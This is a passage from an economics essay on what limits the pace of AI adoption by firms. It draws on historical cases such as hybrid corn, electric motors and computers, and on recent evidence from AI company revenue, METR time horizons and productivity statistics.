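Faster technical progress can therefore delay adoption. The table keeps the same project but lets the cost fall by a fixed percentage every year:

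| Yearly fall in cost | Best time to adopt | Value of the project today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Now | $10.0 million |
| 30% | In two years | $12.5 million |
| 80% | In one year | $16.4 million |

If the cost falls by 5 per cent a year, the firm should adopt at once, because the savings from waiting would be smaller than the lost benefit. At 30 per cent, it should wait two years. At 80 per cent, it should wait only one, because after that the cost has little further to fall. Someone counting adopters might conclude that a firm that waited two years was slow or badly run, even though it gained by waiting.

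A better model on sale today makes the preparation more worthwhile, but managers who expect a better one next year have a reason to put it off.

Waiting makes sense only if an early adopter is stuck with what it bought. Most AI subscribers aren't, because they get the new model when it comes out. A tidy customer database will also be as useful next year as this year. But a company that reorganises a department around the weaknesses of this year's model, with a team that checks every figure, may have to reorganise it again when the figures become reliable. Such a company could sensibly subscribe now and reorganise later. If many firms reason like this, AI use will be "wide but shallow" without any of them making a mistake.

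Uncertainty is another reason to wait. Suppose the cost stays at $10 million but the project could bring in either $3.5 million or $0.5 million a year, with equal chances. The average is still $2 million, so adopting now is worth $10 million. If the firm will learn which in a year, it can wait and adopt only in the good case, which is worth 35 − 10 = $25 million. Half of that, discounted by a year, is $11.4 million, so waiting is worth more than adopting now. A pilot is a cheap way to get some of the same information sooner, so the many pilots that Barr described may be a sensible stage rather than a sign of hesitation.

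Competition can shorten the wait. The firm in the first example did better to wait because it would still earn $2 million a year as a late adopter. If a rival would adopt first and keep enough of the firm's customers to reduce that to less than $1.8 million, the firm does better to adopt now. Losing a tenth of the yearly benefit is therefore enough to cancel the advantage of waiting for a 30 per cent fall in cost. McElheran and colleagues expect early adopters to have a lasting advantage in manufacturing, where experience and large volumes bring down costs. But competition can also lengthen the wait if a firm can watch its rivals' mistakes and hire the people who learned from them.

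### Hybrid corn

The classic study of how profit affects the spread of a technology is about seed. Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, gives higher yields than traditional corn. American farmers planted it on about 0.1 per cent of their corn acreage in 1933 and on 96 per cent by 1960. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described its spread in each state and district with an S-shaped logistic curve:

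*P* = *K* / (1 + exp(−*a* − *bt*))

*P* is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *b* is the speed of the change, and *a* sets the starting date. If *K* is 100 per cent and *b* is 1, the share rises from 12 to 88 per cent in about four years.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains each of the three numbers largely by profit. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than traditional corn almost everywhere. A 15 per cent gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre where the yield is 50 bushels, but only three where it is 20. Farmers switched fastest where yields were already high, as in Iowa, and where each farm grew a lot of corn. The ceiling was close to 100 per cent in the main corn states, but only about 30 to 60 per cent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where hybrids were profitable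 only on the better or irrigated land.

The starting date depended more on the technology. Farmers in parts of Iowa had hybrids on a tenth of their corn land by 1936, but farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good southern ones appeared only in the mid-1940s, so no Alabama farmer, however capable or willing, could have planted a suitable hybrid in 1936. Profit also mattered, because seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most.

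Even in Iowa, farmers were cautious about hybrid corn. Almost none planted only hybrids the first time, and most began with a small part of their land. A survey would have found a much larger share of farms using hybrids than of corn acreage planted with them, much as surveys now find that many people use AI but for relatively few hours.

Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes the role of profit in the early years. Hybrids gave higher yields in nearly all of 166 comparisons in Iowa field trials between 1926 and 1940. But a higher yield didn't always mean a higher profit, because farmers had to buy hybrid seed every year instead of saving their own. Sutch finds no clear economic advantage as late as 1936, and notes that the evidence for the 15 to 20 per cent figure doesn't come from the first half of the 1930s. He credits the early adoption to a publicity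 campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had money in it. One hybrid then survived the droughts of 1934 and 1936 conspicuously well.

If Sutch is right, promotion and bad weather got hybrids started in Iowa. Most of the regional comparison would still hold, because farmers elsewhere mainly switched after 1936, and Sutch attributes the later spread partly to improving yields. But his account suggests that early adoption is weak evidence that a technology is profitable. In a later essay, Griliches wrote that he wasn't entirely happy with a formula for the adoption curve in which adoption simply rises with time, and that he had also tried one in which it depended directly on profitability.

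### Electric motors in factories

Electric motors spread more slowly than hybrid corn. In 1900 steam engines still supplied around 80 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors supplied about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. The early figures in the table come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, and the last two from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

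| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | about 39% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Paul David, who co-wrote the 2003 essay, made the electric motor the standard comparison for computers. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Many owners at first kept the shafts and used electric motors to turn them, with one motor for each group of machines. This "group drive" left most of the factory as it was. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Owners no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

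David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to existing factories. It didn't pay to scrap a serviceable plant built for steam or water power. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms put up new factories they could design around electricity. For some three decades before that, total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth picked up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

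This is good evidence that redesigning the work can take decades, but it doesn't show that firms alone set the pace. Power from utilities also became much cheaper from about 1914 to 1917, as large central stations replaced the small generators in individual factories. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to other prices than they had been ten years before, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. The higher wages gave employers a new reason to reorganise. David and Wright think the surge needed all of these changes together.

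### Computers and the productivity J-curve

By the late 1980s American companies had been buying computers for decades, but labour productivity had grown by only about 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987, as Money and Banking recalls. From the mid-1990s productivity grew by close to 3 per cent a year for about a decade, and the Fed had to interpret this surge as it set interest rates. Part of the surge may have come from firms learning to use computers, and part from better technology, since computers and chips were rapidly getting cheaper in the late 1990s.

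Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that some of the delay was a measurement error. Suppose a company has 100 employees and sells $10 million of goods a year. It takes ten employees off their normal jobs for a year to develop a new system for working with computers. Sales fall to $9 million, so output per employee falls by 10 per cent. But if the new system is worth $1 million and statisticians counted it as an investment, the company's measured output would not have fallen.

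A few years later, all 100 employees are back at work and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity is now 22 per cent above its low point, and part of that rise is a return on an asset that nobody counted. Measured productivity therefore dips before it climbs, tracing a letter J.

The error arises from the way economists calculate total factor productivity. They take the growth of output and subtract the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income:

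*productivity growth* = *output growth* − (*capital's share* × *capital growth*) − (*labour's share* × *labour growth*)

Early on, measured output growth is too low because it omits the new systems that firms are building for themselves. Later, measured capital growth is too low because it omits the systems they have built, so the formula counts those systems' contribution as productivity. Once firms invest in such systems at a steady rate, the two errors cancel.

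Brynjolfsson and his two colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by much more than $1 million, investors may be counting the training and new procedures that came with the computers. By this method, they estimate that US total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the difference. AI's effect was small then but growing.

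Older technologies were also slow to raise productivity. Steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*. Productivity grew by less than 1.5 per cent a year in the first 25 years of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, and then the growth rate doubled in 1915.

The J-curve explains how a valuable technology can look useless for years, but it isn't evidence that any particular technology is valuable. Successes and failures look much the same at first, when firms are spending money and have little to sell for it. Share prices are meant to distinguish them, but do so poorly in a boom, when investors may be paying for hopes or for a company's market power.

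### Does AI follow the curve in American factories?

McElheran and colleagues tested the idea directly on manufacturers. They used the plant survey for 2021, and also followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracked the survivors' growth to 2021. They measured AI use with an index, and most of their results compare firms or plants one standard deviation apart on it, which is a fairly large difference.

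Plants that used more AI had 1.3 per cent lower total factor productivity, after allowing for differences in size, management, equipment and other software. Without those adjustments, they looked more productive. The comparison over time showed a similar loss of about 2 per cent within the same firm.

A third method gives a far larger loss, about 44 per cent. It relies on the roughly 3 per cent of plants in the sample that used more AI because their managers saw no shortage of AI expertise. For the average plant, a loss of that size would reduce profit by about $11 million, nearly wiping it out. The method assumes that managers' answers about AI expertise are related to productivity only through the use of AI. The researchers check this in several ways and find no clear violation, but answers to a single survey question are weak evidence for so large an estimate. The losses of 1 to 2 per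 cent are a better guide to the typical plant.

Firms that used AI in 2017 did better afterwards. Over the next four years, more AI use went with 0.8 per cent higher employment growth, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent. Among younger plants, labour productivity grew about 2 per cent more. Together with the early losses, these gains form a J-shaped curve, though the data don't show when the gains overtake the losses. The later figures also leave out firms that closed, so if AI contributed to some of those closures, the figures overstate the gains.

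The dip at these factories seems to reflect real disruption, whereas the original theory attributes much of it to a flaw in the statistics. AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people in the short run. Plants at least 25 years old bore most of the productivity losses, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked. In particular, fewer ordinary employees knew the production targets or took part in reviewing results. Managers had used those practices to learn what people on the factory floor knew, and the new systems apparently did not replace that source of information. Managers could avoid some of this damage, which supports the view that how a firm adopts AI matters as much as whether it does.

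The study covers predictive AI in physical production, so it doesn't show how deep or long the dip will be for a law firm that starts using a chatbot.

### Is AI easier to adopt than an electric motor?

An employee can start using a chatbot on a computer they already have. AI companies and their partners pay for the data centres, much as utilities paid for central power stations, so the user doesn't have to buy the heaviest equipment.

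AI has spread faster than electric motors did. Motors supplied about 5 per cent of factory power 15 years after their first use in a factory. Generative AI was being used in 6.3 per cent of working hours less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, because a motor did all the work of the steam power it replaced, while a person may get only a little help from AI in an hour of using it.

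But cheap equipment doesn't remove the slowest part of the change. Adding a motor to an old shaft was also a fairly small job, and the larger gains came later. An employee who uses AI to write the same weekly report for the same meeting is at much the same stage as a factory with group drive. Hybrid corn was similar. Griliches assumed that it needed little new investment, and Iowa's farmers increased its share of their corn land from under 1 per cent in 1933 to 99.5 per cent in 1943. But Sutch points out that its full gains depended on synthetic fertiliser and on tractors, which let farmers plant rows closer together because they no longer had to leave room for a horse.

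Unlike motors or seed, AI can do some of the preparation itself. An AI agent can write the code that connects an insurer's four databases. This lowers the cost of adopting now, but a manager who expects next year's agents to do the job for half the price has another reason to wait. AI helps less with decisions that upset people, such as taking away supervisors' power to approve claims.

New firms don't have to take anything away from anyone to organise around a new technology. The electric factories of the 1920s were largely new buildings, and younger plants coped better with AI in the manufacturing study. Many of the heaviest AI users on Ramp are venture-backed companies that could organise their work around AI from early on. If that pattern holds, older firms will reorganise in earnest when these companies begin to take their customers. That could take a long time in industries that are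 hard to enter.

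## Is the technology itself still a limit?

The cost of reorganising might make a company slow to use AI that works, but managers may also be holding back because AI doesn't yet work well enough for most of what their employees do. The podcast host Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses talk of slow diffusion as "cope", a comforting excuse for what AI still can't do.

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring. Companies take on new people all the time without redesigning the business first, and skilled immigrants settle into jobs soon after they arrive. An AI system with the abilities of a good employee should be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's files and messages in minutes, and the company could run as many copies of a good system as it liked, without the guesswork of interviews. Patel concludes that if companies still aren't putting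 AI into most jobs, it is because AI can't do them.

Patel thinks AI's main shortcoming is that it can't learn on the job. He describes a biologist who looks at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel thinks it wouldn't be worth the trouble, because each lab prepares slides differently and the biologist's next small task would need another round of training. A new colleague could learn from a few corrections. Most jobs are full of tasks like this, which differ between companies and from one day to the next.

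If Patel is right, some of what economists call complementary investment makes up for a capability that AI lacks. Suppose an insurer spends a year writing down its unwritten rules so that an AI system can follow them. An economist would count that work as a cost of reorganising, but it would be unnecessary if the system could pick up the rules as a new employee does.

The comparison with hiring has a weakness, though. Companies absorb people quickly because they already have contracts, managers, insurance and disciplinary rules designed for people, and the law is fairly clear about who is to blame when an employee makes a mistake. Much of this doesn't fit an AI system. Skilled immigrants face similar barriers. Even an excellent surgeon trained abroad usually has to repeat years of hospital training before practising in the United States.

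### How reliability decides which uses are worthwhile

METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR has found steady exponential growth in this measure. In January it expanded its tests from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. On the new tests, the time horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 14 hours and 30 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026.

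Few companies would accept work that is wrong half the time. If METR requires success in 80 per cent of attempts, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 63 minutes. Newer models do better, but a model's best results are still a poor guide to what a company can rely on it to do. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and they come with clear instructions, which the biologist's work lacks.

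An invented example shows how much reliability matters. A report takes an employee 60 minutes to write. AI can draft it almost instantly, but she needs 20 minutes to check the draft, and if it is bad she writes the report herself. If *p* is the share of drafts that are good, her average time in minutes is

20 + (1 − *p*) × 60

She saves no time when only a third of the drafts are good, ten minutes when half are, and 37 minutes when 95 per cent are. If the drafts were reliable enough that she could stop checking them, she would save nearly the whole hour. But if checking took 40 minutes, as it might for a contract, AI that was right half the time would slow her down. A manager who tried AI in 2024 and gave up may have been right then but be wrong now, even if nothing at the company has changed.

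Software development is the clearest case of rapid change, and AI agents work best there. Programmers can check much of the code by running automatic tests, and they can usually undo a mistake. Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A company's engineering and personnel departments have the same chief executive and lawyers, so caution at the top can't explain why engineering spends so much more. AI's skill at the work is the obvious explanation, though engineering teams were also unusually well prepared because they already kept their code in one place with a record of every change.

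### What do AI companies' sales show?

If reorganisation alone set the pace, AI companies' sales should grow about as fast as their customers can reorganise. Anthropic's sales have grown much faster. The figures up to May 2026 come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the last two come from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. The October figure is an estimate. The figures are annualised, meaning that a recent period's sales are scaled up to a full year.

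| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | $65 billion |
| October 2026 | $80 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Companies getting better at reorganising can't alone explain a twelvefold increase in a year. Much of the demand came from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public launch in mid-2025.

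Customers were getting better models for less money. Price cuts that came with new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had bought just as much without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent rather than 47 per cent.

These sales have made part of Patel's argument out of date. In December 2025 he wrote that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could do what knowledge workers do, and that AI companies' revenue fell short by a factor of 10,000. He expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030. Anthropic's $80 billion and the more than $40 billion that Fortune (2026) reported for OpenAI in August already total about $120 billion a year, though the two companies may calculate their figures differently. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions, so the gap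 has shrunk to a factor of a few hundred at most. But revenue is a poor measure of ability, because competition could push the price of a $100 task down to $1 even if AI does the task perfectly.

Anthropic's growth also overstates the growth of overall AI use. Payments through Stripe to all AI businesses roughly doubled in the year to November, so some of Anthropic's customers must have come from its rivals. And because the top 1 per cent of firms on Ramp account for most of the revenue AI companies get from Ramp's customers, sales can rise sharply while the typical firm hardly changes.

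Spending also doesn't prove that customers are getting their money's worth. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Forty per cent of the companies reported that AI cut their costs by less than 10 per cent, but as many as 60 per cent may have saved more, and a 10 per cent saving would be large for most technologies.

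Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. The customers who were ready may have already bought most of what they want, or a shortage of computing power may have held growth back. Anthropic had to buy extra capacity on short-term contracts at much higher prices, which suggests that customers wanted more than it could easily supply. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale documents, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

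### What did the executives tell the Fed?

Max Levchin, Affirm's chief executive, told Warsh that AI had made the company's engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 per cent, Brown reports. These are probably two versions of the same figure, since an engineer who builds five features in the time that one used to take builds each at a fifth of the cost.

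It isn't clear how Levchin measured productivity. AI makes it easy to produce more features, but customers may not want them, and hurried code can cause trouble years later. Amazon worried about this enough to send its engineers a memo in October telling them to judge AI-assisted engineering by long-term outcomes, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tells Engineers Outcomes, Not Tokenmaxxing, Define AI Success* (2026). ("Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible.) Even if Levchin's figure is right, it covers one department. In a company where engineering makes up 20 per cent of costs, an 80 per cent saving there lowers total costs by 16 per cent.

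Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, said that the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year, a surge the company had never seen in its 15-year history. This is a simple count, unlike a claim about productivity. But Stripe may have won business from competitors, and many of the new businesses could be tiny or soon close. AI could have caused the surge by making products cheaper to build, but Collison's figure alone can't establish that.

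Erik Wexler, who runs the Providence health system, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments were saving some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. One doctor had called it "life-changing". Wexler said "some", so the average saving is probably smaller, and Brown gives no comparison with doctors who don't have the tools. If doctors used to finish their notes at home in the evening, the saving improves their lives without letting them see more patients.

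The Fed chose its speakers and had little reason to invite an executive whose AI project had failed. So the speakers' accounts can't show what is typical, but they are better evidence of what is possible. If Levchin's figure is even half right, AI that any company can buy is good enough to transform software development at a lender.

That supports the economists as much as their critics. Other lenders can buy the same AI, so if they get much less from it, the reason is probably how they use it. The critics can reply that the reason is the kind of work each company does. An executive whose company mostly writes software will see more benefit from AI than one whose company mostly packs boxes.

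PYMNTS's *Chewy Puts a $50 Million Price Tag on AI Productivity* (2026) reports that the customer assistant at Chewy, an online pet-supplies retailer, resolves about 30 per cent of chats without a human. Chewy expects AI to cut its costs by about $50 million in its 2027 financial year, but that is less than half a per cent of its annual sales of more than $10 billion.

### How start-ups spread a technology that older firms are slow to use

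Start-ups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own, according to Brown. They often have less to lose. If an AI agent introduces a fault into a payments system with 50 million users, the company may end up in court, whereas a start-up with 200 users can apologise and fix it. The same AI, making errors at the same rate, can therefore be good enough for a start-up but too risky for an established company.

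A new company also has no old systems to replace. Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks warned at the conference of a coming "technology rebuild" (Stan, 2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*). If he is right, established firms have far more to rebuild than new ones.

Start-ups can spread AI through an industry even if no older firm changes anything. Suppose new firms that rely heavily on AI have 2 per cent of sales in an industry that isn't growing. They will have about 23 per cent after six years if their sales rise by 50 per cent a year, or 32 per cent after four years if their sales double every year. How quickly they grow depends largely on how easily customers can switch, which takes an afternoon for expense software but longer for hospitals.

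Start-ups can also sell to the older firms. A start-up that makes software for writing up medical appointments can work out once how to connect it to a common records system, then sell it to hundreds of hospitals. Each hospital still has to train its doctors but avoids much of the technical work.

The managers of an established company can decide when it adopts AI, but they can't stop a new company from adopting it first. As AI makes it cheaper to start a business, it weakens those managers' control over the timing, which complicates the claim that firms set the pace.

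### Does the law hold AI back?

Marc Andreessen took a third position at the conference. He distinguishes fast-changing industries such as technology and media, where innovation raises productivity and lowers prices, from health care, education and housing, which change slowly because of regulation, limited competition and other barriers. In his words, the slower industries "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". Since they account for some of Americans' biggest expenses, he thinks AI may do little for economic growth, however good it gets, and may destroy fewer jobs than people fear.

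If Andreessen is right, neither better models nor better managers would help much. A school can't replace a teacher with AI if the law requires a teacher in every classroom. Weak competition also slows adoption, because a hospital that will keep its patients anyway loses little by putting off a difficult change.

Wexler's doctors don't fit this argument well, since they work in one of the industries that Andreessen says can't change quickly. Regulation doesn't stop other firms from adopting AI either. Businesses in health care and social assistance are slightly more likely to use AI than the average American business. Those in finance and insurance, which is also heavily regulated, are more than twice as likely to use it as those in retail, which is lightly regulated.

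The technology may still limit what firms do with it. An AI tool that writes up an appointment leaves the doctor in charge, so it needs few changes in the law. But rules about who may diagnose and prescribe would restrict an AI system that saw patients by itself. A doctor with a transcription tool is like the factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old overhead shaft. Andreessen's argument is much stronger if it is about the equivalent of a new factory, such as a clinic where one doctor supervises AI that handles most routine visits.

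Andreessen's account of prices is less convincing. The economist William Baumol offered a different explanation in the 1960s. Hospitals and schools have to raise wages to compete for workers with industries where productivity grows quickly, so their costs rise even without regulation. Housing also has a technological problem, because AI can't yet hang a door. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since he invests in companies that would gain from looser rules.

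### A simple rule for adoption

All three positions fit a single rule. Let *V* be the value to a firm of what AI can do in a particular use, *F* the cost of reorganising to make it work, and *L* the legal risk, measured as the expected loss. The firm adopts AI for that use if

*V* > *F* + *L*

It may still wait if it expects better terms next year, but it won't adopt if the condition fails.

The economists claim, in effect, that *V* is already large and that differences in *F* determine who adopts AI. Patel argues that *V* is too small in most jobs because AI doesn't learn as it works, and that *F* is high for the same reason. In Andreessen's slow industries, *L* is so large that *V* and *F* hardly matter.

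Better AI can change all three terms. It raises *V* by doing more of the work. It lowers *F* if it can connect a company's databases or make sense of its messy files. It can also lower *L* by making fewer mistakes, though it can't remove a rule that reserves a task for a licensed professional.

Suppose an AI system for claims is worth $3 million to an insurer, but reorganising to use it would cost $2.5 million and the expected legal loss is $1 million. The insurer would expect to lose $500,000 on the project. A slightly better model, a cheaper reorganisation or a law limiting the insurer's liability could each make up the difference. In a case like this, no single factor is the limit.

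The reason one firm adopts AI before another can differ from the reason more firms adopt each year. Suppose 100 firms would all gain the same *V* from AI and face no legal risk, and their reorganisation costs are spread evenly from $100,000 to $10 million. If *V* is just over $2 million, 20 firms adopt. A year later, better AI has raised *V* to just over $3 million, and 30 firms adopt. In either year, a researcher who compared the firms would find that reorganisation costs entirely explain which ones use AI, but the increase from 20 to 30 is entirely due to better technology.

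Pace means change over time, so comparing firms or workers at a single moment can't show whether firms or technology set it. Counting adopters can't show this either, because adoption would also have risen from 20 firms to 30 if the technology had not improved and every firm had cut its reorganisation costs by a third.

### Which evidence separates the explanations?

Bick and colleagues found that people who do the same tasks and could buy the same AI often differ in whether they use it. This is strong evidence that something besides AI's general ability determines who uses it. For the reasons above, it is much weaker evidence about why use grows.

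Model releases offer a better test. Use should jump after a much better model comes out if capability sets the pace, but rise steadily if firms' own preparations do. The evidence so far suggests that preparation matters more for light users and capability more for heavy users. The share of American firms using AI rose by about two-thirds of a percentage point a month from late 2025 to October 2026, roughly as firms had predicted. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and late May, in the months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

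A new model seems to matter most to firms that already use AI heavily, because they can switch to it and give it more work immediately. A firm that has never used AI may not notice the release. But only the timing links the model to the surge in sales, and Anthropic was also winning customers from OpenAI. A careful study would follow the same firms before and after a release, and compare changes in AI use between tasks the new model does much better and tasks it does about as well as the old one. If use grew mainly for the tasks it does much better, capability would be the likely cause.

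Differences between industries suggest that what AI can do matters more than regulation. Information and finance use AI far more than retail does, and much of their work is reading, writing and calculating, which AI does well. Their managers may also be better at adopting new software, so the comparison doesn't rule out the economists' explanation.

Comparing new and old firms in the same industry is the best test of reorganisation costs, since both can buy the same AI and mostly face the same laws. The evidence tends to support the economists. Start-ups hand more work to AI, and younger factories lost less productivity when they adopted it. But many of the start-ups on Ramp that use AI heavily are technology companies, so they differ from older firms in their work as well as their age. Comparing new and old insurers, or new and old law firms, would be more convincing.

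"Firms, not tech, set pace" can be read in three ways. The reading that technology doesn't matter clearly fails, because it can't explain why engineers use so much more AI than their colleagues or why sales grew so fast as models improved.

The claim that technology matters but isn't the current bottleneck is partly right. It holds for ordinary office tasks, such as preparing reports, where many people could gain from AI that their colleagues already use. But technology is still a bottleneck in the jobs Patel has in mind, where workers learn many small things that nobody has written down, and in work where checking AI's output takes nearly as long as doing the task. It also limits the heaviest users, who seem to buy more whenever the models improve.

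The most plausible reading is that firms decide when to adopt AI, within technological limits that keep changing. The law also limits adoption, mainly for uses that would replace a professional rather than help one. The evidence for this reading is weakest for the typical firm, because adoption has risen too steadily to be linked to any particular AI model.

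## Has AI raised productivity yet?

AI has probably made American workers slightly more productive, but the effect is too small to detect in economy-wide figures. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth is above the average since the early 2000s, but growth had already sped up in 2023, when few firms used AI.

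### When did productivity growth pick up?

The first two rows of this table come from Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). The rest come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, including two of its quarterly *Productivity and Costs* releases (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Average since the early 2000s | 1–1.5% a year |
| 2024 | 2.7% |
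| Year to the third quarter of 2025 | 1.9% |
| Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

News reports usually lead with a more dramatic number, the quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. This is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted all year, so it magnifies any error in the quarter about fourfold. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, though only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an annual rate of 4.9 per cent for a quarter in which productivity was only 1.9 per cent higher than 12 months before.

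According to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, productivity growth sped up at the beginning of 2023 and averaged 2.7 per cent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. ChatGPT had been released only a few weeks before the speedup began, and as late as September 2023, fewer than 4 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

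Economists on the Fed's staff don't credit AI with the pickup either. In a November 2026 paper, Carollo and colleagues looked at data-centre investment, AI companies' revenue, adoption and prices, and reviewed the research on jobs and productivity. They conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth have been small so far, and that the pickup "likely reflects factors that predated the diffusion" of generative AI. One such factor may be the surge in new businesses since 2021, which Yotzov and colleagues mention in another context. New firms often bring better methods and draw workers away from less productive rivals.

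The dates are good evidence that AI didn't start the pickup, but weaker evidence about what has kept it going. Whatever raised growth in 2023 may have faded since and AI may have taken its place, which would leave total growth much the same.

The staff economists finished most of their analysis in June 2026. Anthropic's sales kept growing rapidly after that, so their paper doesn't cover a period in which the heaviest users bought much more AI. The official figures for that period show no matching jump in productivity, which grew more slowly over the year to the third quarter of 2026 than over the year to the end of 2025.

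Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may rise further over the next several years as workers and firms learn to use it better. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, also expects the gains later. Three days after the San Francisco conference, he said they could come "in the future" but didn't estimate when (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

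The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a $400 bet on how much productivity will grow this decade. Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, is optimistic. But even if he wins, that won't prove AI was responsible, because several of the years of strong growth came before most firms had adopted it.

### How much should AI have added by now?

Economists turn savings on single tasks into a gain for the whole economy with an approximation known as Hulten's theorem. It resembles Bick and colleagues' formula, but uses shares of costs instead of shares of work. For a technology that makes some tasks cheaper, it comes to

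*gain in productivity* ≈ *share of all costs affected* × *saving on those costs*

Suppose people use AI in tasks that take up 5 per cent of working hours, that it saves 20 per cent of the time those tasks take, and that labour makes up 60 per cent of the economy's costs. AI then affects 5 per cent of 60 per cent, or 3 per cent, of all costs. Saving a fifth of that adds

0.05 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.006

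or 0.6 per cent, to productivity.

This is a gain in the level of productivity, so the economy gets it once and keeps it. If firms take three years to reach that level of use, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth for three years and then nothing. If they take ten years, it adds 0.06 points a year, which is too little to notice. Baily, Byrne and colleagues also expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but say its contribution to growth depends on how fast the economy gets there, and that this process has historically been slow.

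The St. Louis Fed puts actual use at 6.3 per cent of working hours. With the same 20 per cent saving, the gain in total factor productivity is about 0.8 per cent. Output per hour could rise by more, perhaps 1.3 per cent, once firms had bought enough equipment to match the extra work their staff could do.

This comes to 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to the middle of 2026. Productivity growth since 2023 has been well over a percentage point above its old average, so AI could explain a modest part of the difference. It could explain most of it only if it saves far more than a fifth of people's time.

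Forecasts made with this kind of arithmetic vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add at most 0.66 per cent to American total factor productivity over ten years. They compare it with a 2023 forecast by Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs that generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade, which would raise labour productivity by about 16 per cent in all.

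Acemoglu's figure already looks too low. At today's level of use, AI has passed his ten-year maximum if it saves people more than about 17 per cent of their time on the tasks they use it for. The Goldman forecast would require a much bigger change than any so far, something like people using AI in half of all working hours with a time saving of 30 per cent.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formula assumes that people use the time they save productively. An employee who finishes a report early may instead have an easier afternoon, which benefits her without increasing her employer's output.

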